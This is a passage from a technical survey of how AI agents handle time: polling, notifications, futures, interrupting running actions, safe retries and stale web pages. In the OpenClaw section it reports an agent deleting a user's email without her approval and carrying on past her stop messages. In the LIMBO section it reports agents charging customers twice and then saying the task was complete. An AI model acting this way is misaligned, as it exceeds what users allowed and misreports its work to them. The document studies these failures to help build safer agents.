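| Seconds between checks | Cost of checks per second | Cost of lateness per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
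| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The two terms in the total are equal at the best interval. Halving or doubling that interval raises the total by only a quarter, so a rough estimate of the event rate is good enough. Because of the square root, if each check uses four times the resources, the agent should wait only twice as long between checks.

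Checks are expensive for a language model because each one usually takes another model call. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that every "still pending" message takes up space in the context and makes useful information harder to find. A small program can do the checking instead and call the model only when something has changed. If this lowers the cost of a check from 1 to 0.01, the best interval between checks in the example falls to 1 second, and the total cost of checks and lateness falls to 0.02 per second.

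The formula assumes that a result is equally likely to arrive at any moment. That is reasonable for messages from strangers but wrong for a job that usually takes 40 seconds. Checking such a job after 10 seconds is a waste, so the agent does better to estimate when the job will finish and check then.

### Learning how long to sleep

She and her colleagues tested whether language models can make that estimate. Their simulated agent manages a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers on which Kubernetes software runs and restarts programs. The agent has just started one of three jobs, which take 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. It can sleep for as long as it chooses or check whether the job is done. A check returns only "pending" or "done".

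Models have some idea of how long a command will take before they run it, because its text reveals a lot about the work involved. One group of researchers compares downloading a small software package with downloading a huge one. An average over past downloads would give the same estimate for both, but a model can read the package's name and expect a longer wait for the large one.

Each model went through 12 rounds. The prompt included a summary of the round before, with the action, the number of checks and the total time, so the model could adjust its estimates without any change to its weights. The score for a round was

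number of checks × exp((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true)

where T_true is when the job finished and T_confirm is when the agent found out. A perfect score is 1, and higher scores are worse.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long, cautious waits and shortened them over the rounds. GPT-5.1's waits were close to the right length from the start. Qwen3-next waited 60 seconds every time, which was long enough for all three jobs, and its scores were competitive even though it didn't learn from earlier rounds.

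The scoring formula helps explain why such a crude habit did well. Suppose a job takes 40 seconds. An agent that checks once, after 60 seconds, scores exp(0.5) = 1.65. An agent that checks after 30 and 42 seconds scores 2 × exp(0.05) = 2.10, which is worse, although it found out 18 seconds sooner. With the penalties from the polling example, the first agent's total would be 21 and the second's only 4. The formula from She et al. suits jobs where checking too early does damage, but most status checks are harmless.

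The evidence for learning is also weaker than the title suggests. Gemini and Claude started with a cautious estimate and gradually reduced it, but the prompt had recommended this strategy, which She and colleagues acknowledge was expert guidance. The test does show that models can carry out such a strategy and keep separate estimates for different jobs.

Sleeping has the same weakness as blocking if nothing can wake the agent early. An agent that sleeps for 60 seconds won't read the user's "stop" until the 60 seconds are over. A sleep also needs a time limit in case the result never comes.

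### Telling the agent when the result is ready

With notification, the agent doesn't have to guess when to check, because the program adds the result to the model's context when it arrives. If handling a notification costs as much as a check, one notification per event would cost 0.02 per second in the polling example, a tenth of the cost of the best polling schedule. Polling has a lower cost only when r is greater than 2h/c, or two events per second in the example, because a single check can then collect several messages.

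A notification can arrive while the agent is doing something else, so the program needs rules for when to deliver it. Ginart and colleagues built a voice assistant that works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call. The program starts it and adds a "request sent" message with an identification number to the context.
2. The model continues the conversation, or starts other calls.
3. When the tool finishes, the program puts the result in a queue with the same identification number and a priority.
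4. The program delivers the result at once if the assistant is idle. By default, a result can also interrupt the model while it is generating text, but it has to wait if the assistant is speaking or the user is talking.

Developers can give an urgent tool a higher priority, so that its result interrupts speech as well. If the user interrupts the assistant, the program records only the part of the generated text that the assistant had spoken aloud. Otherwise, the model would respond as if the user had heard all of it.

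Messages carry time stamps, and the program adds a clock message every five seconds. This information could have helped the vending agents, because Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered by comparing two times.

Ginart and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 sometimes mishandled messages that arrived out of order, even with special prompting. They therefore trained Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o further on examples of asynchronous tool use. They report that this made the models follow the message format more consistently, but provide only sample recordings and no measurements. OpenAI had just released a voice interface that also supported asynchronous tools, but gave few details of how it worked.

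*Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, 2024) describes AsyncLM, a system that delivers tool results while the model is still writing. It inserts an interrupt into the text as soon as a tool returns. An interrupt could corrupt a half-written tool call, so AsyncLM holds interrupts back during stretches of output called critical sections. If the model has nothing useful to do without a result, it can set a trap, which pauses generation until the result arrives.

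AsyncLM finished tasks 1.6 to 5.4 times as fast as an agent that made its calls one after another. The timings for GPT-4o, one of the models tested, came from emulation, so they estimate what a real service would achieve.

The framework by Yakushev and colleagues also delivers messages while the model is reasoning. It works with standard programming tools such as events, locks and queues, so a developer can make one process wait for a pop-up window or a caller's interruption while another continues.

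### Writing with a placeholder

With blocking, polling or notification, an agent that needs the ticker symbol for its next call has to wait for it. Feng and colleagues get around this with futures, which programmers have used since the 1970s. A future is a placeholder for a value that doesn't exist yet. Their system, AsyncFC, would handle the Alpha Tech case as follows:

1. The model requests the ticker symbol. The program starts the lookup and immediately returns a placeholder, f1.
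2. The model requests the price, with f1 in place of the symbol. The program returns a second placeholder, f2, and holds the request back.
3. The lookup finishes. The program puts ALPH into the waiting price request and starts it. Before the model's next turn, it also adds a message that f1 stands for ALPH.
4. If the model needs to know the price, for example to decide whether to buy, it calls a function named await_future and pauses until f2 has a value.

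The placeholder gives the model something correct to write where AsyncTool's agent invented a symbol. It also counts as a result, so it satisfies interfaces that require one directly after every call. AsyncFC therefore works with existing models without retraining.

Running calls early can change what they do, as in the example of the folder and the file. AsyncFC avoids this by running all calls in the order the model wrote them, unless the developer has marked what each function reads and changes. With those marks, the program can identify calls that don't affect each other and run them together. If a call fails, the program cancels only the calls that depend on it, then reports to the model which call failed and which ones it cancelled.

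How much time this saves depends on the task. Let T_LLM be the time the model spends generating, T_tool the total running time of all tools, and T_cp the running time of the longest chain of calls that have to follow one another. The largest possible speed-up is

(T_LLM + T_tool) / max(T_LLM, T_cp)

Suppose the model generates for 20 seconds and makes three tool calls that take 10 seconds each, and the third call needs the second's result. A blocking agent takes 20 + 30 = 50 seconds. With futures, the longest chain of calls takes 20 seconds and can fully overlap with the model's generation, so the task can finish in as little as 20 seconds, 2.5 times as fast. If all three calls form a single chain, the task takes at least 30 seconds. If the model has to read each result before it can decide on the next step, nothing can overlap and the task takes 50 seconds.

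Measured gains are smaller than in this ideal example:

| Task | Model | Speed-up | Accuracy before | Accuracy with futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, two questions at a time | GPT-4o | 1.26× | 54.8% | 53.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.40× | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Multi-turn tool use, 10-second delays | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.17× | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Questions that need several facts | GPT-4o | 1.24× | 75.0% | 75.0% |

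None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The web search result comes from only 31 pairs of questions, and the drop is one question, so that test couldn't have detected a modest loss. The software test is more convincing because it has 300 bugs, real tools and a 2026 model. Ordinary parallel calls made the same agent only 1.04 times as fast. In the last test, the "tool" was another call to the language model, which worked on part of the question while the main model continued.

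AsyncLM's speed-ups were much larger, at up to 5.4 times, but the two systems ran different tasks, and the structure of a task limits the possible speed-up. Feng and colleagues also paired the web search questions to create work that could overlap, because a single question contained little of it.

Feng and colleagues recommend futures for actions whose results the model doesn't need in order to continue, such as booking tickets or sending emails. A placeholder lets the model treat one of these calls as finished, as the vending agents did with their orders, and the paper's accuracy tests hardly cover this risk. The program prevents a dependent tool call from running too soon, but it doesn't check what the model writes to the user. If a booking fails after the model's last turn, AsyncFC starts another turn so that the model can respond, but by then the user may already have read that the tickets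 are booked.

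## What happens when an action is still running and plans change?

While an action is running, the agent may learn something that makes finishing it a bad idea. In the ticket purchase, the user writes "stop" at second 12, with 8 seconds of the payment left. The agent can either interrupt this persistent action or let it finish. An ordinary MDP can't represent that choice because every action finishes in one step.

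### Actions with a duration

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) lets actions take different lengths of time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the expected reward for each action while it runs, and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the number of steps needed to reach it. The distribution is joint because the next state and the number of steps can depend on each other. For example, a slow taxi ride is more likely to end in a missed train.

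Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, built such long actions out of ordinary ones. Their word for a course of action is an option, and it has three parts:

- The start condition is the set of states in which the agent may begin the option.
- The policy picks an ordinary action at every step while the option runs.
- The stopping rule gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

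An option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A stopping rule can also limit the number of steps, so that the option eventually ends even if the door is still closed. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step.

The best value the agent can get from state s is then

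V(s) = max E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′) ]

where the maximum is over the options available in s, k is the number of steps the option takes, and s′ is the state in which it ends. The only change from the ordinary equation is that the discount factor is raised to the power of the duration. Suppose γ is 0.9 and no reward comes along the way. An option that reaches a state worth 10 in three steps is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. One that reaches a state worth 12 in six steps is worth only 6.38, so the agent should take the quicker one.

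Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP with a fixed set of options is an SMDP, provided the agent runs every option to its end. This condition limits when the agent can change plans. A robot on its way to open a door can still steer around a chair, because the option's policy responds to every new state. But if a fire alarm goes off, the robot can't choose a different option until it has opened the door. In a simulated patrol by Li and colleagues, an agent that could break off a routine resolved far more alarms than one that had to finish it first.

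### The interruption theorem

Suppose the agent knows two values at every step. Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with the current option o, and V(s) is the value of choosing again in the current state s with the same policy. Both are calculated as if the agent will run every later option to its end. Under Sutton and colleagues' rule, the agent stops the current option whenever Q(s, o) is less than V(s).

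According to their interruption theorem, an agent that follows this rule does at least as well from every state as one that never interrupts. It does strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting. The proof changes one option at a time:

1. Let the agent interrupt only its first option, and then return to the old policy for good. Nothing differs until the interruption. At that moment the agent gives up Q(s, o) and gets V(s), which is larger, so it can't lose on average.
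2. Now allow it to interrupt the next option too. The same argument applies, and it applies again to every option after that.

Sutton and colleagues tested the rule on an agent that had to cross an open space using seven controllers, each of which headed straight for one landmark. Running each controller until it reached its landmark took 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turned towards the next landmark before reaching the current one and needed 474 steps. The shortest possible path took 425, so interruption eliminated most of the extra steps. In another test, the agent had to push a mass to a target using two controllers, the first of which brought the mass to a complete halt halfway. The task took more than 200 steps without interruption and 121 with it.

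The improvement requires very little computation. The agent already needs these values to choose its options, so the improvement only adds a comparison at each step.

### When stopping has a price

The theorem assumes that stopping is free. If it costs c, the agent should interrupt only when

V(s) − c > Q(s, o)

Suppose continuing is worth 6 and switching is worth 9. If cancelling loses 2, switching leaves 7 and the agent should interrupt. If cancelling loses 4, switching leaves 5 and the agent should continue. An agent that ignored this loss would interrupt in both cases, and in the second it would do worse than an agent that never interrupts.

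The comparison also shifts as the work progresses. Suppose a job gives a reward of 10 after ten steps, with γ at 0.9. Continuing is worth about 3.5 at the start, 5.9 with five steps left and 6.6 with four. If an alternative is worth 6 throughout and stopping carries no penalty, the agent should switch while five or more steps remain and finish the job once four or fewer remain. The calculation depends on how much work is left, not on the effort already spent.

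Half-finished work causes problems when the agent's state omits it. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has moved half of them. In the theorem, V(s) is the value of choosing again with records in two places, so it already accounts for the cleanup. But if the agent's state shows only that no job is running, V(s) is the value of choosing with no cleanup to do. That value is too high, so the agent will interrupt the move when it shouldn't.

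An agent that stops an option partway may also be in a state where no other option can start. For example, a robot holding a full pan can't start a task that needs empty hands. The theorem also assumes that the agent's value estimates are correct. If they are noisy, the agent may switch from one task to another and back, incurring a penalty each time it stops.

### Holding one action for several steps

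The simplest long option repeats one action for n steps, whatever happens. This helps learning because fewer decisions separate a choice from its reward. It also helps exploration. An agent that moves left or right at random is typically about √T steps from its starting point after T steps. If it holds each choice for n steps, the distance is about √(nT), so holding for four steps doubles it. But the agent can't respond to an event in the middle of a hold until the hold ends, which is n/2 steps later on average.

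Sutton and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in a grid of four rooms, where one move in three goes the wrong way. Their options were more flexible than a held action because each steered the agent to a doorway and corrected its course on the way. When the goal was a doorway, two rounds of calculation with these options found the best plan from every cell, while each round with single moves extended the plan by one cell.

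The doorway options also got the agent to the goal much sooner during learning, even on its first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only doorway options did worse in the long run than one with single moves, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between doorways. Giving the agent both kinds avoided this problem. Unlike an option, a held action can't correct its course, so it would probably do even worse. Robots that carry out a chunk of planned movements face the same trade-off.

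### A time-out doesn't show that an action failed

So far the agent has been able to see how far its action has got, but software agents often can't. When a program sends a request and gives up waiting, this time-out shows only that no reply came in time. The request may never have arrived, it may still be waiting in a queue, or the service may have carried it out and the reply got lost. A retry is right if the request never arrived, but in the other cases it can repeat the action, for example by charging a customer twice.

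*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents make this mistake. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. It inserts a fault into one request and records everything that took effect. The agent can usually look up earlier charges or messages, and it can wait on a simulated clock or ask a human operator. Every task ends with an instruction to do each action exactly once. The experiments covered nine models and 25,930 runs.

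The table shows how often a fault led to a duplicate. The leading models are six recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Six leading models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply got lost | Time-out | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, but the service reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| It ran 90 seconds later | Time-out | 56% | About 70% |
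| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The leading models nearly always check whether an action went through before retrying it, so a lost reply does little harm. Checking doesn't help if the original request is still on its way. For example, an agent may find no charge and charge the customer again, and then the original charge goes through too. If a request is delivered twice, the agent has no reason to check.

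Li also proved that checking can't solve the problem by itself. A request that has vanished and one that will run after a long delay look the same to the agent, because every look-up gives the same answer until the delayed request runs. An agent that always completes the task when the request has vanished has to retry at some point. It will also retry when the request is only delayed, and then both the retry and the original request will run. To avoid this, the agent must know the longest possible delay, ask someone who can see more, or risk leaving the task undone.

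Waiting works well if the longest delay is short and known. When every late request ran after 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a program that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

The models' own attempts at waiting went worse. In all 123 runs where an agent waited at least a minute before retrying a late request, the agent produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited for the search index to update, as the tool's description advised, but that delay is unrelated to how long a request can stay in a queue.

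A look-up tool can even increase duplicate actions. When the leading models had no way to check, they asked the operator in 87% of runs and duplicated 13% of actions. When they could check, they acted on the results and duplicated around 30% of the actions that were unsafe to repeat. Li found a similar effect with a safety program that checked before each retry and informed the model that it did. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its duplicates on late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

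### Making a retry harmless

A request is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing. Setting a support ticket to "closed" is idempotent, and charging 50 euros isn't. An idempotency key is a label that makes a charge safe to repeat:

1. Before the first attempt, the agent makes up a unique label and sends it with the payment.
2. The service carries out the payment and stores the result under that label.
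3. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result and charges nothing.

This works even if the original request is still on its way, because whichever copy arrives second has no effect. The agent can retry without first finding out what happened to the original.

In LIMBO's normal setup, only billing and one social network accept keys. When Li made keys available for every action that was unsafe to repeat, the agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The retry has to use the same key as the first attempt. Among retries of late requests, 432 reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries produced a duplicate. Twice an agent changed the key for the retry, once by adding "-retry1", and both times the customer-facing action happened twice.

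It's therefore safer for the software around the model to pick the key and attach it to every attempt. That software can also make things worse by automatically retrying failed requests without telling the model, as many programs do. When Li simulated these retries without keys, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

These figures don't show how often agents pay twice in practice, because Li deliberately introduced a fault into the runs. They may be too low for a given fault, since few users tell the agent to do everything exactly once, as the prompt in these runs did. Without that instruction, duplicates on late requests rose from 58% to 71%. Users are also unlikely to hear about duplicates, since the agent reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs that had one.

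### Cancelling and undoing

Cancelling an action is itself a request, so it can arrive too late or time out. For example, an agent that tries to cancel a payment should treat it as pending until the service confirms that it has cancelled or completed the payment.

Once the payment has gone through, the agent needs a compensating action, which is a new action that reverses the effect of the old one, such as a refund. Compensation rarely restores everything. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and someone who has read an email still knows what it said. LIMBO counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

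The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism, a way to undo earlier steps, in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. It also warns that agents that restart after a crash and replay their earlier actions can send a payment or message a second time.

Some newer systems borrow the transaction from databases, where a group of changes either all become final or all get undone. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a holiday:

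1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. Atomix makes the reservations at once, because it can cancel them later.
2. The agent writes a confirmation email. Atomix holds it back and returns a message that it is queued.
3. If every step succeeds and no earlier work on the same bookings is outstanding, Atomix makes the reservations final and sends the email.
4. If the flight fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

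Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which a task stopped partway and its email should not have been sent. Atomix sent none. A system that relied only on compensating actions sent 400, and one that restored a checkpoint and retried sent 200. Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for each tool. When the researchers wrongly labelled the email as reversible, 300 were sent, so the protection depends on developers labelling each tool correctly.

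The benefit for ordinary recovery is less clear. On customer-service tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, GPT-4.1 with Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%), the checkpoint system finished 16 (53%), and six other methods finished between 0 and 7%. In a harder simulation with four agents, shared orders, outgoing confirmations and a 10% fault rate, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean, compared with 63% for the checkpoint system, but three other methods were within five points of Atomix.

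*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds outward-facing actions in an outbox so that the system can check the whole task before sending any of them.

Holding back an action, such as sending an email, lets the user cancel it before it takes effect. This doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to the email before it can continue. A task with two held emails can also end up half done if the first is sent and the second fails. Atomix can only report this, because there is no way to make two unrelated mail servers either both send or both not send.

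### A stop message that didn't stop anything

All of this assumes that the agent receives the news that should change its plan. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, couldn't stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Fortune). OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

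Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"* and describes the screenshot of her chat. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting anyway. At 6:01 pm she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

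Yue explained that her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software summarizes older parts of a conversation to make room. The summary lost her instruction to wait, so the deletions themselves were not a timing failure. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a later exchange in which the agent told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. But she had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the reply is poor evidence that the instruction was still in the model's context during the deletions.

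Timing is a likely reason the agent didn't stop. By default, OpenClaw collected any messages that arrived during a run and delivered them together after it ended, according to its *Command Queue* (January 2026). A stop command could bypass the queue only if the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". Commenters told Yue afterwards that a plain "stop" would have worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*.

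None of Yue's three messages matches that list. After the incident, OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". The release notes from a few days later (OpenClaw, 2026) also list "do not do that".

This fits late delivery well but doesn't prove it. Yue hasn't published which version or settings she used, and it's unclear from her account whether the messages reached the model. The model could have read them and continued anyway, which would be a failure to follow instructions rather than a timing problem.

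OpenClaw has since changed its default. Its settings now differ mainly in when a new message can take effect:

| Setting | When a message sent during a run takes effect |
|---|---|
| Collect (the old default) | After the whole run has ended |
| Steer (the new default) | Before the model's next decision |
| Interrupt | Immediately, by ending the run |

With "collect", the agent is like one that must finish its option before it can choose again. "Steer" shortens the option to a single round of tool calls. According to OpenClaw's later documentation, tools already running finish first, but the program can skip calls that are still waiting. A new message may still arrive too late to interrupt a large command. One command in Yue's screenshot was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, and under "steer" it would run to the end before the model read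 "stop".

Replit's *Message Queue* describes a coding agent that makes the same distinction. The agent holds new messages until its current turn is over, but the user can press one button to move a message into the turn or another to stop the turn. Buttons are easier to use here than chat messages because the user doesn't have to guess which words the program will recognize.

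## What goes wrong when a page changes between looking and clicking?

Web pages keep changing after they load. Advertisements arrive late, prices refresh and login codes expire, so a browser agent may click based on an outdated view of the page. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) cites an average of 6.5 seconds between looking and acting on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. Programmers have long known the same problem with ordinary files, which can change after a program checks them and before it uses them.

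### The race between checking and using

Suppose a program has to email "report.txt" if the file is small enough. It checks the size and finds it within the limit. Before it opens and attaches the file, another program replaces the report with a much larger file of the same name. The first program then attaches the large file, even though it carried out both steps correctly.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. It happens because a file name can refer to one file now and another a moment later. There are two standard remedies. The program can open the file first, then check and send that open file, so that a later change to the name has no effect. Or the operating system can check and act in a single operation, such as "create this file only if no file has that name".

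Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the same race on the home page of Forbes. An agent decides to click on an article. While it is deciding, an advertisement loads over part of the spot it has chosen, and the click opens the advertisement. Jiang and colleagues define the failure by the condition

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state of the page when the agent observed it, s_u is the state when the action takes effect, and Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The second half of the condition, that a refers to different things in the two states, is enough on its own, because this can't happen unless the state has changed. A clock ticking in the corner changes the state but not what the click refers to, so it causes no failure.

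### Layout, data and expiry

To test agents on this race, Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a set of nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule and cover three kinds of change.

In a layout change, something else takes the target's place. On one page, a subscription pop-up covers an "Enter" button that leads to an article, so a click on the same spot starts a subscription. On another, an advertisement loads late, pushes a product down and takes its position.

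In a data change, the layout stays the same but a value changes, as in the train ticket purchase. In DynWeb's example, the agent can spend up to 600 dollars on a plane ticket, and the price rises from 500 to 700 dollars before the agent clicks "buy". The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent can't notice the change there.

In an expiry, the next step stops being valid. For example, a one-time login code lapses while the agent is working out where to type it, so the site rejects the code. The agent can request a new one, but if it always thinks for longer than a code lasts, it can repeat this forever. Expiry fits the formal condition less well than the other two kinds and is closer to a missed deadline, because the agent types the same code into the same field whether or not the code has lapsed, and only the server's response differs.

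### Ten agents, fourteen cases

Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on the nine DynWeb pages and on five real sites. The real cases were rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, the Apple share price on Yahoo Finance, the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once. None of the real cases involved expiry.

| Agents | Layout (5 cases) | Data (7 cases) | Expiry (2 cases) |
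|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use | Failed none | Failed all | Failed both |
| The other seven | Failed all | Failed all | Failed both |

These results show that the agents had no protection, but not how often agents fail in everyday browsing, because Jiang and colleagues designed the DynWeb pages to change while the agent was planning. Two of the real cases are also very strict. The share price and the Bitcoin price change every few seconds, and the agent fails if the price it reports is no longer the one on the page, so even a person reading the price aloud would sometimes fail.

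### Why clicking on coordinates is fragile

The seven agents that failed the layout cases choose a point on the screen, such as 640 pixels across and 378 down, and click whatever is there. The other three specify an element of the page, such as the link with a certain identifier. If that link moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else. As in the first remedy for files, the agent identifies the object itself rather than its position.

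Whether an agent fails when the layout changes depends on how it acts, not on how it reads the page. Midscene, one of the ten, reads the page's structure but clicks on coordinates, and it failed every layout case. Clicking on elements instead of coordinates doesn't help with the other two kinds of change, because the "buy" button is still the right button after the price has risen.

Addressing elements can also cause errors, because the agent usually reads them from a text description of the page, which can be older than the screenshot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, collected 42 cases from 11 live websites where a price ticker, clock or counter had changed between the two. They gave the text and the screenshot to four open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and asked for the value on the screen. The models gave the outdated value from the text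 in 38% to 88% of cases. With the screenshot alone, they were right at least 94% of the time on a larger set of mismatches from live sites, which shows that they could read the screen.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues made the text disagree with the screen and had one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, specify what to click in different ways. The model followed the wrong text in 11% of cases when it gave coordinates, 64% when it gave an element's identifier and 98% when it gave the element's text label. But its coordinates were wrong in 43% of cases even when the text and screen agreed. A developer using this model therefore has to choose between coordinates, which often miss, and identifiers or labels, which depend on the text being up to date.

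*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to tools that gave the agent wrong information about the interface. This includes reports of elements that never existed as well as outdated ones, so outdated information accounts for at most that share of the failures.

### Checking just before acting

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to watch the page while the model is thinking:

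1. When the agent observes the page, the program starts two monitors that are built into browsers. One records added or removed elements and changes to text and important attributes, such as whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The model chooses an action while the monitors run.
3. Just before the action, the program looks at the records. If they are empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels it and alerts the user that the page has changed.

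They added this check to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in every case without the check, but no wrong action got through with it. Warning the model in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which makes sense because a warning doesn't give it a newer view of the page.

The drop from 100% to 0% measures only whether the program stopped the wrong action. An agent that refused to do anything would also score 0%. In the pop-up case, the user still doesn't have a summary of the article. Stopping is still better than guessing. Trying again after a time-out could duplicate an action, but here the program cancels the action before sending it, so the agent can safely choose again.

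The check adds less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains, because the check and the click are separate commands and the browser reports changes with a slight delay. How much this matters depends on how often the page changes. If relevant changes come at random, once every 30 seconds on average, the chance of at least one during 10 seconds of planning is

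1 − e^(−10/30) = 28%

and the chance of one in the remaining gap is 1 − e^(−0.13/30), or 0.4%. Jiang and colleagues also ran 2,000 trials in which the page changed around the time the agent was due to act. Five wrong actions got through.

### False alarms on busy pages

The monitors cannot distinguish changes that are relevant to the task from those that aren't. They skip some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement can trigger an unnecessary alert.

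The planning time needed for one click rises steeply as a page changes more often. Suppose the agent starts again after each alert, planning takes T seconds, and the page changes at random, on average r times per second. The page stays unchanged during planning with probability e^(−rT), so the agent needs e^(rT) attempts on average. With 10 seconds of planning and a change every 30 seconds, that is 1.4 attempts. With a change every 5 seconds it is 7.4, or more than a minute of planning. With a change every 2 seconds it is about 148, or 25 minutes. If an advertisement refreshes exactly every 5 seconds, the agent never finishes planning, so it never clicks.

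Su and colleagues tested a check of this type, an earlier method called PUSV, on 49 tasks with live pages such as dashboards, carousels and games. The tasks come from DynaCU-Bench, which Li and Shi (2026) introduced in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*. PUSV compares a fresh screenshot with the old one before every click. It cancels the click if the area around the target looks different or if more than 0.2% of the other pixels have changed noticeably, so a small animation anywhere on the page can stop a click.

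Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch, uses a small model with 0.8 billion parameters to judge whether a change matters. Before a click, the model compares close-ups of the target from the old and new screens. It answers fixed questions about whether the same element is still there, whether a new pop-up covers it, and whether the area changed in a way that matters for the click. If its confidence that there is a problem is at least 80%, NightWatch discards the click and the agent looks at the screen again. NightWatch can also interrupt the agent's reasoning when something important appears, and it ends the pause after an action as soon as the page has settled.

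| Agent's model | No check | Pixel check | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 39.5% | 33.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.7% | 32.0% | 34.7% |

The pixel check lowered success with both models, mostly on dashboards and short-lived notifications. These drops are small for a test of 49 tasks, even with three runs of each. Su and colleagues also rebuilt the version without a check inside their own software and ran it again with MiMo. It scored 33.3% instead of 39.5%, a drop as large as the one they attribute to the pixel check.

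The evidence is better for discarding outdated clicks. When Su and colleagues removed only that step from NightWatch, the share of actions sent after their target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%, and the success rate fell from 44.2% to 36.1%. The step was triggered only about 6% of the time, so most clicks went ahead without delay.

### Look again, or correct the click?

When a check finds a relevant change, the agent can start over with a new screenshot, but that takes as long as the first attempt, and the page may change again in the meantime. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) compared starting over with keeping the original action and with having the program correct the action's details from the latest screen without calling the model again. The table shows successes out of 100 with Qwen3.8-27B.

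| What changes while the model is choosing | Keep the action | Start over | Correct the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Starting over with a second model call works if the page changes once and then stays still. On the slow balloon, it is worse than doing nothing, because the original click would still have hit the target. The second call added as much as 6.1 seconds, while a correction took about a millisecond.

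The corrections are so fast because Chen and Wang wrote a separate rule for each task, such as "find the balloon and use its new position". A general agent would need a rule for anything it might click. Correction also works only if the agent should still take the same action. If the layout changes, the agent can click the new position, and if a code expires, it can type the new one. But if the price rises to 700 dollars, the agent has to reconsider whether to buy. In one of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal similarly reverses after two seconds, and they conclude that the agent needs to make a new decision.

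Chen and Wang distinguish an action that was already outdated when the agent committed to it from one that became outdated on its way to the application. Checking and correcting can prevent the first failure. The second happens after the last check, in a gap like Jiang and colleagues' 0.13 seconds, so the only remedies are to deliver the action faster or to have the application do the checking.

### Checking and acting in one step

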